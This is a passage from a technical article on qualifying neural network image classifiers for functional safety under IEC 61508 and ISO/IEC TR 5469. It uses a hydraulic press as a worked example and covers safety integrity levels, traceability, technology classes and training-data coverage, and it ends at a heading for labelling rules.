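# Building and running neural network classifiers that can be qualified for functional safety

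## Functional safety and neural network classifiers

Functional safety is the engineering discipline that deals with protective systems, which use sensors, logic and actuators to stop a machine, close a valve or cut a power supply before somebody gets hurt. It covers the part of overall safety that depends on those systems working correctly. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) places functional safety, along with guards and protective devices, after removing a danger from the design and before warning users in a manual in its order of priority. The document is the Indian edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on artificial intelligence in safety systems, and it reproduces many of the standard definitions.

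The basic standard for functional safety is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The IEC published the parts of the first edition in 1998 and 2000. Standards for process plants, machinery, railways and cars derive from IEC 61508. The 2010 edition is still the latest published. The final vote on its successor, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closes on 13 November 2026.

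A neural network classifier is a program that assigns an input, usually an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. Instead of being written by an engineer, its rules come from training, which adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program's answers fit a collection of labelled examples. IEC 61508, by contrast, developed around software that engineers write to a specification and can trace back to it line by line.

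### Hazards, safety functions and failures

A hydraulic press illustrates the vocabulary. The press is the *equipment under control*, the standard's term for machinery, apparatus or plant used in manufacturing, transport, medicine or any other activity. The electronics that run its normal cycle are classed separately, as the control system. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, here the heavy moving ram. A *hazardous event* is an event that may result in harm, such as the ram descending while a hand is underneath. A *safety function* brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, in respect of one specific hazardous event. The press is in a *safe state* when the ram is still and cannot fall. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent state. The difference matters for classifiers because a machine that can safely stop can do so when the classifier's answer is doubtful.

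A *random hardware failure* comes from physical degradation or disturbance, such as a relay contact welding shut or a bit flipping in a memory chip. Engineers cannot predict when a particular relay will fail, but they can estimate the failure rate for relays of that type. A *systematic failure* has a deterministic cause, such as a wrong limit in the code or a case missing from the specification. Every copy of the product has the same fault, so only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation removes it. Engineers concentrated on random failures when safety functions were purely hardware, and shifted their attention to systematic failures as more of these functions were implemented in software.

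By this definition, a classifier's mistakes are systematic failures. The weights are fixed after training, so on deterministic hardware the same image always produces the same answer. If the network misclassifies an image of a crumpled glove as a metal part, it will do so every time it receives that image. The error rates that engineers quote, such as errors per thousand test images, reflect chance in which images turn up, not in how the network classifies them. A flipped bit in the memory that holds the weights, however, is an ordinary random hardware failure.

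### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by how dependable they must be, from safety integrity level (SIL) 1, the lowest, to SIL 4. A risk assessment sets the level. Suppose a pressure vessel would exceed its limit once in ten years without protection, and once in 5,000 years is tolerable. The safety function then has to reduce the frequency by a factor of 500, so it may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed. This is a probability of 0.002, which falls in the SIL 2 band.

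A *demand* is an occasion on which the function has to act. Where demands come once a year or less, the target is an average probability of failure on demand. Where they come more often, or where the function continuously keeps the equipment safe, the target is a frequency of dangerous failures per hour. IEC's 2025 draft of the standard's definitions lists high-demand and continuous operation as separate modes, but both share one set of targets. A poster from the vendor PR electronics gives the same target bands for IEC 61511, the process-industry standard.

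| Level | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |

The upper limit for SIL 3 in the right-hand column, 10⁻⁷ per hour, amounts to one dangerous failure in about 1,140 years of continuous running. The limit doesn't count safe failures, such as when a function halts the press for no reason.

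Two cautions apply to these numbers. First, engineers can calculate a failure rate for relays and chips, but for systematic failures IEC 61508 relies mainly on development techniques, which it grades by SIL. Second, a SIL applies to the whole safety function, from sensor to actuator. BSI, the British standards body, has published the draft scope of the third edition, which includes a note that engineers can apply the standard to part of a safety function but cannot state a final SIL for that part. Strictly, then, a neural network can be part of a SIL 2 safety function but cannot be rated SIL 2 itself.

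### The V-model, and four words for checking

Safety engineers commonly arrange development in a V. *Workflow for Safe-AI* (Veljanovska and Doran, 2025), a paper from the ZHAW School of Engineering in Switzerland, describes the usual form. The left side goes down through requirements, system design, architecture design and module design, each more detailed than the one before. Code is at the bottom. The right side goes up through tests of single units, groups of units and the whole system, and ends with validation against the original requirements. Every test on the right has a document on the left that specifies the correct result.

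Veljanovska and Doran apply this V to the small Python programs that check their network files, but not to the network's weights. It is hard to see how they could, since no design document states what an individual weight should be.

*Verification* checks the output of one phase against the requirements that the phase began from, such as code against its module design. *Validation* checks whether the finished system suits its intended use. A system can pass every verification and still fail validation if its specification was wrong. *Qualification* means producing evidence that engineers can rely on a component or a tool, such as a compiler, for a stated use. *Certification* is a formal statement by a third party that a product or process meets the requirements of a certification scheme. IEC does not issue these statements itself. The foreword to its 2025 draft of the general requirements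 leaves them to independent certification bodies, and an annex sets minimum levels of independence for the people who verify, validate and assess. A *qualifiable* classifier is one that its developers could justify, with evidence, to an independent assessor, which is a more modest claim than certification.

Machine-learning practitioners also use the word "validation", but more narrowly, to mean scoring a trained network on examples they kept out of training. A good score describes the network's behaviour on those examples, whereas safety validation concerns a complete machine in the place where people will work beside it.

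### How a convolutional classifier works

The basic unit of a network is a small sum. Doran (2022), in *Security and Safety Aspects of AI in Industry Applications*, describes it as a multiply-accumulate unit: it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and rectifies the result, which in the commonest form means replacing a negative total with zero. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, the output is

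y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

Units stand in layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next.

In a *convolutional* network, the usual kind for images, the early layers slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across the picture. The Sobel kernel, a classical edge detector that engineers designed by hand, has the rows (−1, 0, 1), (−2, 0, 2) and (−1, 0, 1). Over a patch of uniform brightness, the products add up to zero. Over a patch with brightness 0 on the left and 1 on the right, they add up to 4, so the kernel responds to vertical edges. The layer records this response at every position, which produces a map of where the edges are. AlexNet, the image classifier that Veljanovska and Doran use, has 96 channels in its first layer, each with its own kernel. Later layers combine the maps into responses to corners, outlines and larger patterns. The network's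 kernels are learned in training rather than designed by engineers.

To set the network's weights, developers collect labelled images and train the network from arbitrary starting weights. For each image, the software compares the network's output with the label and computes a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. Back-propagation then works backwards through the layers to calculate how the loss would change with each weight, and the software moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. After many passes through the data, the developers test the network on images they held back, roughly 30% of the total in Doran's account. If the results are poor, they train again or change the layers. Doran notes that the success of this process depends largely on the developer's intuition and experience, with no mathematical model to guide it.

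The last layer produces one score per class. A standard final step, *softmax*, turns the scores z₁ to zₖ into positive numbers that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)).

The class with the largest value is the answer. If a network with the classes disc, square and triangle gives an image the scores 2, 0 and −1, softmax converts them to 84%, 11% and 4%, and the answer is "disc". Subtracting ten from every score gives −8, −10 and −11 but leaves the percentages unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores.

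A standard classifier has no "don't know" output. Its percentages must add up to 100 across the classes it was trained on, so a classifier for discs, squares and triangles will label a photograph of a glove as one of the three. Engineers can discard any answer below a threshold such as 95%, which helps with images that fall between two classes. But the threshold is not guaranteed to reject an object unlike anything in the training data, since such an object may still score far higher on one class than on the others. A fourth class for "anything else" would need training examples of every other kind of object, which nobody can collect.

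### Which wrong answers are dangerous

Which classifier error is dangerous depends on how the safety function uses the output. A press might have two cameras, each with its own classifier. The first is used to detect hands, and the safety function stops the ram when the classifier reports one. A missed hand is dangerous, while a false alarm delays production by a few seconds. The second is used to check the workpiece, and the press may close only when the classifier reports the expected shape. Here a false report is dangerous, because the ram comes down on some other object and shatters it. If the classifier misses a correct workpiece, the press stays open.

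Accuracy, the usual measure of a classifier, hides this difference. A network that makes ten mistakes on 1,000 test images is 99% accurate whether all ten are dangerous or none is. A safety analysis has to list the dangerous pairs of true class i and reported class j, and add up only those:

P(dangerous error) = sum over the dangerous pairs of P(i) × P(j given i).

The first factor, how often class i occurs, depends on the workplace, so the same network can be acceptable on one production line and unacceptable on another.

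In Doran's example of product inspection, manufacturers accept that the classifier will reject some good products in order to avoid passing faulty ones. He treats "good" as the positive class, so a faulty product that passes is a false positive. An engineer who counts defects as positives would call the same error a false negative, so "dangerous error" is a clearer term.

He also put typical false positive rates at 0.5% to 5% and concluded that classifiers should advise, not decide. He gave this range in 2022 without a source, so it is best read as an experienced engineer's estimate. Even the low end is far outside the SIL table. If a wrong object reaches the press once an hour and the classifier passes 0.5% of them, that is 0.005 dangerous errors per hour, 500 times the upper limit for SIL 1. This calculation assumes there is no other safeguard between the classifier and the ram.

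Retraining can also change which errors a network makes, rather than just removing some of them. Doran trained a network on two similar platforms with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, for 1,000 passes each, using software that shuffled the data at random. The recognition rates were similar, but the false positives differed in number and position, so an engineer who studied the first network's mistakes would have learned little for certain about the second's.

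### Parameters that an engineer can defend

Conventional safety systems follow a pattern that Veljanovska and Doran call "sample, compute, actuate". The system samples a sensor, computes a result with a few parameters, and drives an actuator. For example, a temperature cut-out might read a thermometer and close a fuel valve if the reading exceeds 120 °C. The engineer can justify this limit to an assessor because the vessel is rated to 150 °C, the sensor can be off by 5 °C, and the temperature keeps climbing for a while after the valve shuts, with the rest left as margin. Each part of the justification can be traced to a data sheet or a measurement.

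A network also samples, computes and actuates, but it has millions of parameters, sometimes as many as a billion, derived from data whose origin is often uncertain. The developer can explain the value of any one weight only by saying that training produced it. A more basic difficulty is that developers turn to machine learning, as Doran points out, because they cannot otherwise define the features that should decide a classification. Without that definition, they cannot write the specification.

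The Bureau of Indian Standards text accepts that a model learned from data can be transparent and complete enough to show that it meets safety requirements, provided a known scientific relationship links its inputs to its outputs. Problems arise when no such relationship is available, as is mostly the case when recognising objects in photographs. If the training images then leave out an important case, the model is wrong about it, and a surplus of common cases can bias it against rare ones that are just as real.

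Veljanovska and Doran argue that determinism matters more than explainability for the safety of a neural network. They are right that an assessor can do little with a system whose answers vary from run to run. But determinism makes a network's errors reproducible without making them rare. Their design accounts for this by adding a simple trusted function that checks the network's answer.

### A camera that confirms a shape

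The running example is their application, detecting anomalous shapes in industry. A camera photographs an object, AlexNet classifies it, and a machine may act only after the system has confirmed the object's shape. Veljanovska and Doran consider such tasks, where little depends on context, more tractable than driving a car. They name no particular machine or hazard, but the press with the workpiece camera fits their description. Its safe state is a stationary ram, and the dangerous error is a false confirmation. The function needs only a handful of shapes, far fewer than a large network can distinguish.

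Work on this classifier begins with hazard analysis, then moves to data requirements and training. The next steps are checking that training left the network's structure unchanged, dividing the model into a dependable part and an ordinary part, and generating code. Hardware fault detection, a runtime check of each answer, and testing follow, and an independent assessment comes last.

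## What IEC 61508 requires and where a trained network does not fit

IEC 61508-3, the part of the standard that covers software, sets out a lifecycle that runs from written safety requirements to a validated program and continues through every later change. On the press, the software is everything between the camera and the signal that lets the ram move: the code that reads the image, the trained AlexNet, and the code that acts on its output.

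### From requirements to modification

The lifecycle starts with the software safety requirements specification. Lundteigen, in a course chapter on IEC 61508 for the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, treats this document as a contract between the system's requirements and the software design. It covers what the software must do, how fast, in which operating modes, and what must happen when something fails. Lundteigen's sample entries, for a process plant, require the software to trip the reactor on high pressure, to do so within 500 milliseconds, and to go to a predefined safe state if the pressure signal is invalid. An engineer can write similar entries for the press, such as requiring the ram to stay up if no answer arrives within 200 milliseconds or if the camera stops sending images.

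The next steps follow the V from architecture through module design, code and tests to validation. In the architecture, developers decide how the program will detect and respond to faults, and they choose a programming language and tools. They write a separate plan for validation. If somebody later changes the program, developers use an impact analysis to identify the affected modules. They verify those modules again and, if the impact is large enough, revalidate the whole system.

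Traceability links these steps in both directions. The 200-millisecond requirement can be traced forward to a timer module in the architecture, a page of design, perhaps thirty lines of code, and a test in which the answer arrives one millisecond late. Tracing every requirement this way reveals any that nobody has implemented. Each line of the timer code can also be traced back to the requirement it implements, which exposes code that no requirement calls for.

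Traceability soon stops being useful for the classifier. The requirement to confirm a disc only when the object is a disc can be traced forward only to the whole file of weights, because training adjusted all the weights together. Each weight traces back to every shape requirement. An assessor therefore cannot use these links to find anything missing or superfluous.

### Techniques graded by SIL

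IEC 61508-3 contains nineteen tables of techniques. Ten follow the lifecycle, from requirements to the final assessment, and nine add detail. Each row names a technique, such as static analysis or black-box testing, and grades it at each SIL as highly recommended, recommended, neutral or not recommended. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) notes, for example, that at high SILs the standard highly recommends formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets a requirement.

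The technique annexes are normative, so developers must comply with them, but the techniques in their tables are recommendations. Omron's *Is It Necessary To Choose Techniques And Measures From Those Recommended*, a vendor's help page, says that the annexes differ in what they require for compliance. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors and developers, accepts alternative techniques that meet the spirit of the standard, as long as the assessor confirms that they suit the SIL. A team that cannot apply a listed technique to its network therefore has to justify a substitute.

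The guide also reproduces an informal scale of rigour from the standard:

| Rigour | Meaning | Recommended minimum for |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Few or no objective acceptance criteria, as in field trials or black-box tests based on judgement | SIL 1 and SIL 2 |
| R2 | Objective criteria that can give high confidence, such as a coverage metric | SIL 3, where available |
| R3 | Systematic reasoning that the required property holds, such as formal proof | SIL 4 calls for the highest rigour available |

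For a classifier in a SIL 1 or SIL 2 function, this looks encouraging for techniques a team can apply, such as black-box testing. The scale grades how rigorously developers apply a technique, so it does not help where they cannot apply the technique at all.

### The entry on artificial intelligence

The table for architecture design has a row titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, from the chip maker Analog Devices, lists its grades as neutral at SIL 1 and not recommended at any higher level.

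A developer may use a technique graded "not recommended", but needs a written rationale that the assessor will accept. The 61508 Association uses the same grades for the independence of assessors, where anyone who picks a "not recommended" option must also give reasons.

Taken literally, the row is also narrower than commonly assumed, because it concerns only artificial intelligence that corrects faults. Nearby entries in the table include fault detection, re-try mechanisms, graceful degradation and dynamic reconfiguration, which are all ways for a running program to cope with faults. The press classifier examines workpieces and does not correct faults, so on this reading the row does not apply to it. Analog Devices reads the row more broadly, as covering any use of AI. On that reading, AI may be used at SIL 1, but its use at SIL 2 or above calls for a justification.

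Neither reading amounts to a ban, but the belief that IEC 61508 bans AI has spread. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), a paper on European law, describes AI as previously forbidden in an industry that works under the standard. Zhang and Li concluded that the standard could not be used to verify neural networks because it does not recommend AI. The literal reading seems better, but it helps a developer little, because a row that does not cover classifiers does not approve them either, and all the other rows still apply.

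The railway software standard has a similar table row, with the wider title "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". The row is neutral for software in the lowest category, basic integrity. A 2026 draft amendment, iTeh's *Railway Applications*, would state that the table is meant for the architecture of safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools. IEC 61508-3:2010 has no such clarification.

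### Which demands carry over

Annex A of ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the edition from the Bureau of Indian Standards, comments on each technique in all nineteen tables, usually to say that the technique is also applicable to AI elements. A note at the start limits the annex to elements that developers can build and review under existing standards, which excludes a deep network's weights. The usual comment therefore does not show that a trained network can satisfy most of IEC 61508-3. The more informative comments distinguish elements that stay the same across applications, such as code libraries, from elements specific to one application, especially the trained model.

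| Lifecycle step | Carries over | Needs reinterpreting | Very difficult for the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Diagrams of layers and data flow; tracing requirements back to safety needs | Formal methods, still a research subject | Tracing forward where nobody can list every case |
| Architecture | Error-detecting codes, fixed memory allocation, guaranteed cycle times | Fault detection, which now includes checks for unfamiliar inputs | Stateless design, which the annex calls inappropriate |
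| Design and coding | Coding standards and language rules, for the libraries | Limits on module size, which become limits on nodes, connections or layers | Coding standards and language rules, for the model |
| Module and integration testing | Interface, performance and black-box tests | Probabilistic testing, which needs a target probability and a specified test set | Formal verification of the whole system; adequate coverage of possible inputs |
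| Validation | Process simulation, modelling, black-box tests | Probabilistic testing, as above | No entry |
| Modification | Configuration management, regression tests | Impact analysis, which also considers whether the model still suits its surroundings | No entry |

The annex's comment on stateless design is odd, because a convolutional classifier with fixed weights is already stateless. It keeps nothing from one input to the next, so the previous photograph does not affect its answer for the current one. The comment would suit a network with internal memory, such as one that follows speech over time, but the annex applies it to AI elements in general.

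Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise. The term can also be applied to a trained network, but there it is much less informative. The most demanding kind in the tables is modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the press code releases the ram if the shape is confirmed *and* the guard is closed. Three tests are enough to show an assessor that each condition affects the release by itself. The ram moves when both conditions are true, and it stays up when only the shape is wrong or only the guard is open.

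A classifier's code consists mainly of loops that multiply and add, and they run in full for every image. Testing a single photograph may therefore bring statement coverage close to 100% without showing whether the classifier will get the next one right. Testing every possible input is not feasible either, because even a black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible versions. The annex acknowledges that coverage of a model is less expressive than coverage of traditional code.

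The annex lists black-box testing as applicable, but choosing the test cases is difficult for a classifier. The superseded first edition of the standard's catalogue of techniques (IEC, 2000) describes how testers use the specification to divide the inputs into ranges in which the program should behave alike. They then test values from permitted ranges, from forbidden ranges, at the limits and at the extremes. For the temperature cut-out at 120 °C, a tester might choose 60, 119, 120, 121 and 400 degrees, and a broken sensor. For the classifier, the tester would need to know where the boundary between discs and other objects lies among all possible arrangements of pixels. A disc with a small chip in the rim may be a disc, a damaged disc or neither. Testers can still run black-box tests, but they have to choose many of the cases by judgement because the specification does not define this boundary.

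### The missing specification

Most of these problems arise because there is no specification written in advance. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the selection of training data and the loss function take its place. The images contain all the information, but nobody has written it down as statements that a tester could check one by one.

In ordinary safety software, developers assign each hazard one or more countermeasures and design these not to interfere with each other, so they can test each one separately. Retraining a neural network can break this separation. Suppose the press classifier mistakes oily squares for discs, so the developers add 500 photographs of oily squares and train it again. The new photographs can alter any of the weights, so the network may now confirm a bent bracket that it used to reject. The team therefore has to test for every hazard again, even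 though it added the photographs to address only one.

Checking the training images cannot replace checking the trained network. Engineers with a trustworthy compiler do not need to trace machine instructions by hand, because a correct compiler preserves the meaning of the source code. Training also turns an input, the images, into a program, but even a well-designed data set does not guarantee that the model will acquire the intended behaviour.

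A more promising reply is that engineers can specify the task without specifying how the network does it. TR 5469 cites IEC 61496 and a related specification for safety sensors, which define the detection of a person and break it down into functions that engineers can trace. For instance, a certain number of pixels or measurement samples must return a value within a stated tolerance, whatever technology the sensor uses. On a public road this soon gets difficult, because a list of all pedestrians has to include a person in a wheelchair and many other cases. The press is easier, because its developers could specify a steel disc 80 mm across, lying flat inside a marked area under a given lamp, and measure whether an object meets that description. They would then know when the network's answer is wrong, but would still have no design document that explains why the network gives it.

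Training images reflect the conditions when they were taken, so a new lamp or a different steel supplier can make them unrepresentative. Updating the network is a modification under IEC 61508-3 and requires repeated verification, so TR 5469 advises planning for updates from the earliest stages of design. Retraining also weakens any argument from a good service record. The catalogue from 2000 accepted field experience only for components that were essentially unchanged, which a retrained network hardly is. It also required use in ten systems in different applications, with 100,000 operating hours and at least a year of service.

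Researchers were working on these gaps well before TR 5469 appeared. Zhang and Li searched six digital libraries, retrieved 950 papers on neural networks in safety-critical control software, and selected 83 published from 2011 to 2018. They sorted the approaches into five groups: robustness, resilience to failures, completeness of testing, assurance of safety properties, and interpretability. They compared the work with nine properties that IEC 61508-3 requires across four lifecycle phases. Correctness, completeness, freedom from built-in faults, and fault tolerance had received the most attention. Few researchers had worked on repeatability. None of the papers focused on a precisely defined test configuration, or on common cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once.

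The survey is now dated, and it covered control software in general, with self-driving cars prominent among the applications. The gaps it found are still worth checking for. For example, two networks that vote on the same workpiece are a weak pair of safeguards if both were trained on the same photographs.

### Technology classes and usage levels

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes by how far existing standards can deal with it. Developers can build and review *Class I* technology under those standards. For *Class II*, the standards are not enough on their own, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For *Class III*, the standards are not enough and no known set of methods would fill the gap.

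A second scale, the usage level, describes what the AI is used for. The right-hand column of the table applies it to the press.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | The classifier confirms the workpiece and the press may close |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network tells maintenance staff that the lens looks dirty |
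| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool proposes limits for the press controller |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A tool proposes the thresholds for an advisory display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A sorting network upstream reduces the number of wrong objects that reach the press |
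| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation | A network on a separate computer counts finished parts |

Existing standards are enough for Class I at every level and for all three classes at level D. Class II at levels A1 to C needs existing methods of risk reduction plus additional ones chosen for the application. TR 5469 gives no approach for Class III at those levels because no adequate set of methods was known when it was published.

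The scheme also limits AI at levels A1 to C to learning offline, during development, because a function that keeps changing moves away from the behaviour that the developers tested. Only level D allows online learning, in which a system keeps adjusting itself in use. Zhang and Li add that fixed weights may make static verification possible, whereas a network that learns in service needs verification at run time. They mention that NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System used both kinds of learning. Under the TR 5469 scheme, the press may not change its own weights between strokes. Engineers can still collect photographs from the running machine, retrain the network elsewhere and install the result through the normal modification procedure.

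TR 5469 assigns a class to each element rather than to a whole product. It divides a machine-learning system into layers, with the application and the trained model at the top and the machine code and hardware at the bottom. The C++ library that performs the convolutions can be Class I, because engineers can specify, review and test it like any other code. The deep-learning model that the library runs is more likely Class II or III.

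Even learned parameters can be Class I if people understand them. For example, an algorithm that fits a straight line to measurements of oil pressure and ram force produces two numbers, which an engineer can compare with the area of the piston. If they agree, it matters little that an algorithm found them. Parameters that engineers set by hand also qualify, so a shape detector built from Sobel kernels and a few chosen thresholds would be Class I. AlexNet has far too many interacting parameters for engineers to check them this way or set them by hand.

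The components of the running example therefore fall into different classes. The timer, the image reader and the convolution library are candidates for Class I. The trained AlexNet is at usage level A1, because the press can act on its output without a person in between. The closest precedent for its class in TR 5469 is a robot that moves materials around a warehouse. A network estimates distances from the robot's camera images, and conventional software turns the estimates into a three-dimensional view and stops the motor if something is too close. TR 5469 rates this network A1 and Class II, and rates a camera network in a car the same way. On this precedent, the press classifier is also Class II.

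That rating deserves some caution because TR 5469 prints the analysis of only one property for each example, so readers cannot check the rest. More fundamentally, Class II means only that developers can identify suitable methods, which may not be good enough for a particular SIL. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a commentary on TR 5469, Ladkin (2024) regards the verification and validation of machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications as an open question. A press developer who cannot name a convincing method for every property that matters should treat the network as Class III, which rules it out at level A1.

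Adding a conventional safeguard that provides all the risk reduction the press needs can make the task easier, because the network's failure is then no longer critical and its usage level drops to C. TR 5469 suggests this kind of separation where engineers cannot build reliable tests for a model. Whether Veljanovska and Doran's trusted checking function could provide this separation depends on how much of the shape the function can confirm without the network.

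### Three stages and a merged lifecycle

For AI that existing standards cannot handle directly, TR 5469 proposes a three-stage realisation principle. The stages are acquiring data, deriving knowledge from the data and from human expertise, and processing inputs to generate outputs. On the press, they correspond to taking photographs, training AlexNet and running it. The stages are meant to include data in the analysis, not to replace the lifecycle.

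Within each stage, developers choose the properties the system should have. They break each property down into topics, find methods that address them, and derive acceptance criteria from the methods. An overall argument then has to show that these criteria fit the level of risk that society or the industry accepts regardless of technology.

In one such chain, from the car example in TR 5469, the property is specifiability, and the question is how to specify what a pedestrian looks like in an image. One topic under this property is the labelling policy, which covers partly hidden objects and the number of people who label each image. Under the sample criterion for lane markings, two people mark the boundaries independently, pixel by pixel, and a third repeats the work on a random 10% of the data. For the warehouse robot, the sample property is verifiability, and one of its topics is how to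 tell when verification is complete. The answer includes a stopping rule that the developers fix in advance.

These chains make sure that a team asks the right questions, but they don't set acceptance thresholds. The labelling example doesn't establish that two annotators are enough for SIL 1 or that SIL 2 needs three, so the team has to find another way to link such criteria to a dangerous failure rate.

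Annex D matches the phases of IEC 61508 with the processes in ISO/IEC 5338, a standard for the lifecycle of AI systems. Most of the matches are unsurprising, such as hazard and risk analysis with risk management, validation with validation, and modification with maintenance. Both standards allow developers to adapt the sequence and repeat a phase, provided they consider the effects on the other phases. This suits machine learning because the first round of training seldom produces an acceptable network.

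The only processes specific to AI are continuous validation, which comes under system safety validation, and knowledge acquisition and data engineering, which come under software design and development. The second placement is hard to reconcile with the statement elsewhere in TR 5469 that the training data replace the specification. If they do, the choice of photographs for the press belongs among the requirements, on the upper left of the V, where an independent reviewer would examine it before anybody trains a network. Zhang and Li describe an earlier proposal that deals with this more directly, a "W-model" for automotive software that joins data development to the usual program development. Annex D is only an example mapping, so developers can still review their data plan as a requirements document.

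### Standards still in draft

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains information but no requirements. iTeh's listing dates the first edition to January 2024. The report's intended successor is ISO/IEC TS 22440, a three-part series of technical specifications. A joint working group is writing it, with members from the ISO/IEC committee on artificial intelligence and the IEC committee on functional safety.

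Part 1 is to contain requirements. Part 2 is guidance, and BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes its scope as AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI as a tool for designing, developing and verifying safety functions. Part 3 contains application examples. The vote on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia. National bodies are still commenting at that stage and the text can change considerably, so a developer can learn from the drafts but cannot yet claim compliance with them.

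The third edition of IEC 61508 is closer to publication and is already at its final vote. TR 5469 does not interpret the row on AI fault correction and gives no settled interpretation of the row on dynamic reconfiguration. It says both rows are under review for future editions. Until the new edition appears, a team building the press has to justify its classifier against the 2010 tables.

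## Turning safety requirements into data requirements

The training images stand in for much of the missing specification, so, like the press's code, they need written requirements, an independent review, a version number and links to the hazards they address.

Clause 9.3 of TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, describes two ways to verify a trained model. Engineers can analyse the model until they understand its behaviour, which is generally harder, or judge it indirectly from how its developers built it. Most of the clause deals with the indirect method, which begins with the hazard analysis. An assessor should be able to find the data corresponding to each risk in that analysis.

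### From a hazard to operating conditions

The safety requirement is that the press's ram may descend only on a steel disc 80 mm across, lying flat in the marked area. To derive data requirements from this, the team lists the wrong objects that could reach the table and the conditions that could make one look like the right disc. Suppose it finds ten kinds of wrong object, including square blanks, bent brackets, chipped discs, discs of the wrong diameter and forgotten tools. Oil, glare, a dirty lens or a gripper covering part of the object could hide the difference. (All figures for the press in this example are invented.)

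TR 5469 also calls for developers to define the limits of use, or operating domain, as precisely as possible, either as a range of inputs or as a profile of real use. For the press, the range might be 400 to 850 lux at the table and a camera tilt of up to 10°. The profile might include wrong objects arriving about once a shift, mostly at night. The team needs the range to decide which photographs belong in the data set, and the profile to work out how much each kind of error contributes to the risk.

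The machine should run only in conditions that the data covers. If the team has no photographs taken below 400 lux, the press needs a light sensor or some other check that keeps the ram up when the light falls below that level.

### How coverage thins out

The team then divides each condition into a few definite values. Suppose it has 20,000 test photographs of wrong objects, spread evenly.

| Condition added | Values | Combinations so far | Photographs per combination |
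|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Dim, normal, bright, window glare | 4 | 5,000 |
| Camera angle | 0–3°, 3–6°, 6–10° | 12 | 1,667 |
| Occlusion by the gripper | None, up to 10%, 10–25% | 36 | 556 |
| Dirt on the lens | Clean, thin film, spots | 108 | 185 |
| Surface of the object | Dry, oily, rusty | 324 | 62 |
| Position | Centre, four corners | 1,620 | 12 |
| Kind of wrong object | Ten kinds | 16,200 | 1.2 |

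Although the average is 1.2 photographs per combination, about 29% of the 16,200 combinations, or 4,700, would have none if each photograph fell into a combination at random. Adding one more condition with three values, such as the steel supplier, would raise the total to 48,600 combinations, and 20,000 photographs could then cover at most 41% of them.

Combinatorial testing offers a weaker but achievable target. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines *t-way coverage* as the share of valid combinations of t values that appear in a data set. With t = 2, the team needs a photograph of an oily object near the edge of the table and one of an oily object in window glare, but not necessarily one with all three conditions. A photograph described by k conditions covers k(k − 1)/2 pairs, the two-way case of a formula in *Metric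 Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023), so each press photograph covers 21 of the 392 possible pairs. Covering all the pairs takes at least 50 photographs, because each of the ten kinds of object has to appear in each of the five positions. Covering every group of three values takes at least 200 photographs.

In Annex C of TR 5469, the expected data coverage depends on the level of the requirement. For low-level requirements, developers should have some data for each attribute linked to a major risk. For middle-level requirements, they should in principle have pair-wise coverage of the particularly relevant risk factors. For high-level requirements, they set a coverage standard for each risk, which may mean covering combinations of three factors. The annex does not match these levels to SILs, so the press team has to justify the level it chooses.

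Pair-wise coverage can miss a failure that needs three conditions together. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs revealed more than 90% of software failures, but recommends adding random tests for larger combinations. That figure is for software in general, and there is little reason to assume it holds for a trained network, because a network has no separate branches for conditions such as oil and glare.

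The result also depends on how the team divides up the conditions, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for models that answer questions about images. Suppose the team describes dirt as one condition with six values (oil or dust, each in three amounts) and lighting as another with six. Pair-wise coverage then takes 36 photographs. If the team instead splits each condition into a kind (two values) and an amount (three values), nine photographs are enough. Both sets have 100% pair-wise coverage, although the second contains a quarter of the combinations. Broad ranges cause a similar problem, since a test set with plenty of photographs marked "dim" could still miss a failure that occurs only between 480 and 490 lux.

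Engineers can use their knowledge of the process to reduce the number of combinations the data must cover. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes one such method, called k-projection coverage. For the press, an engineer might argue that rust and camera angle do not interact, but would have to give a reason that an assessor can check.

### Labelling rules

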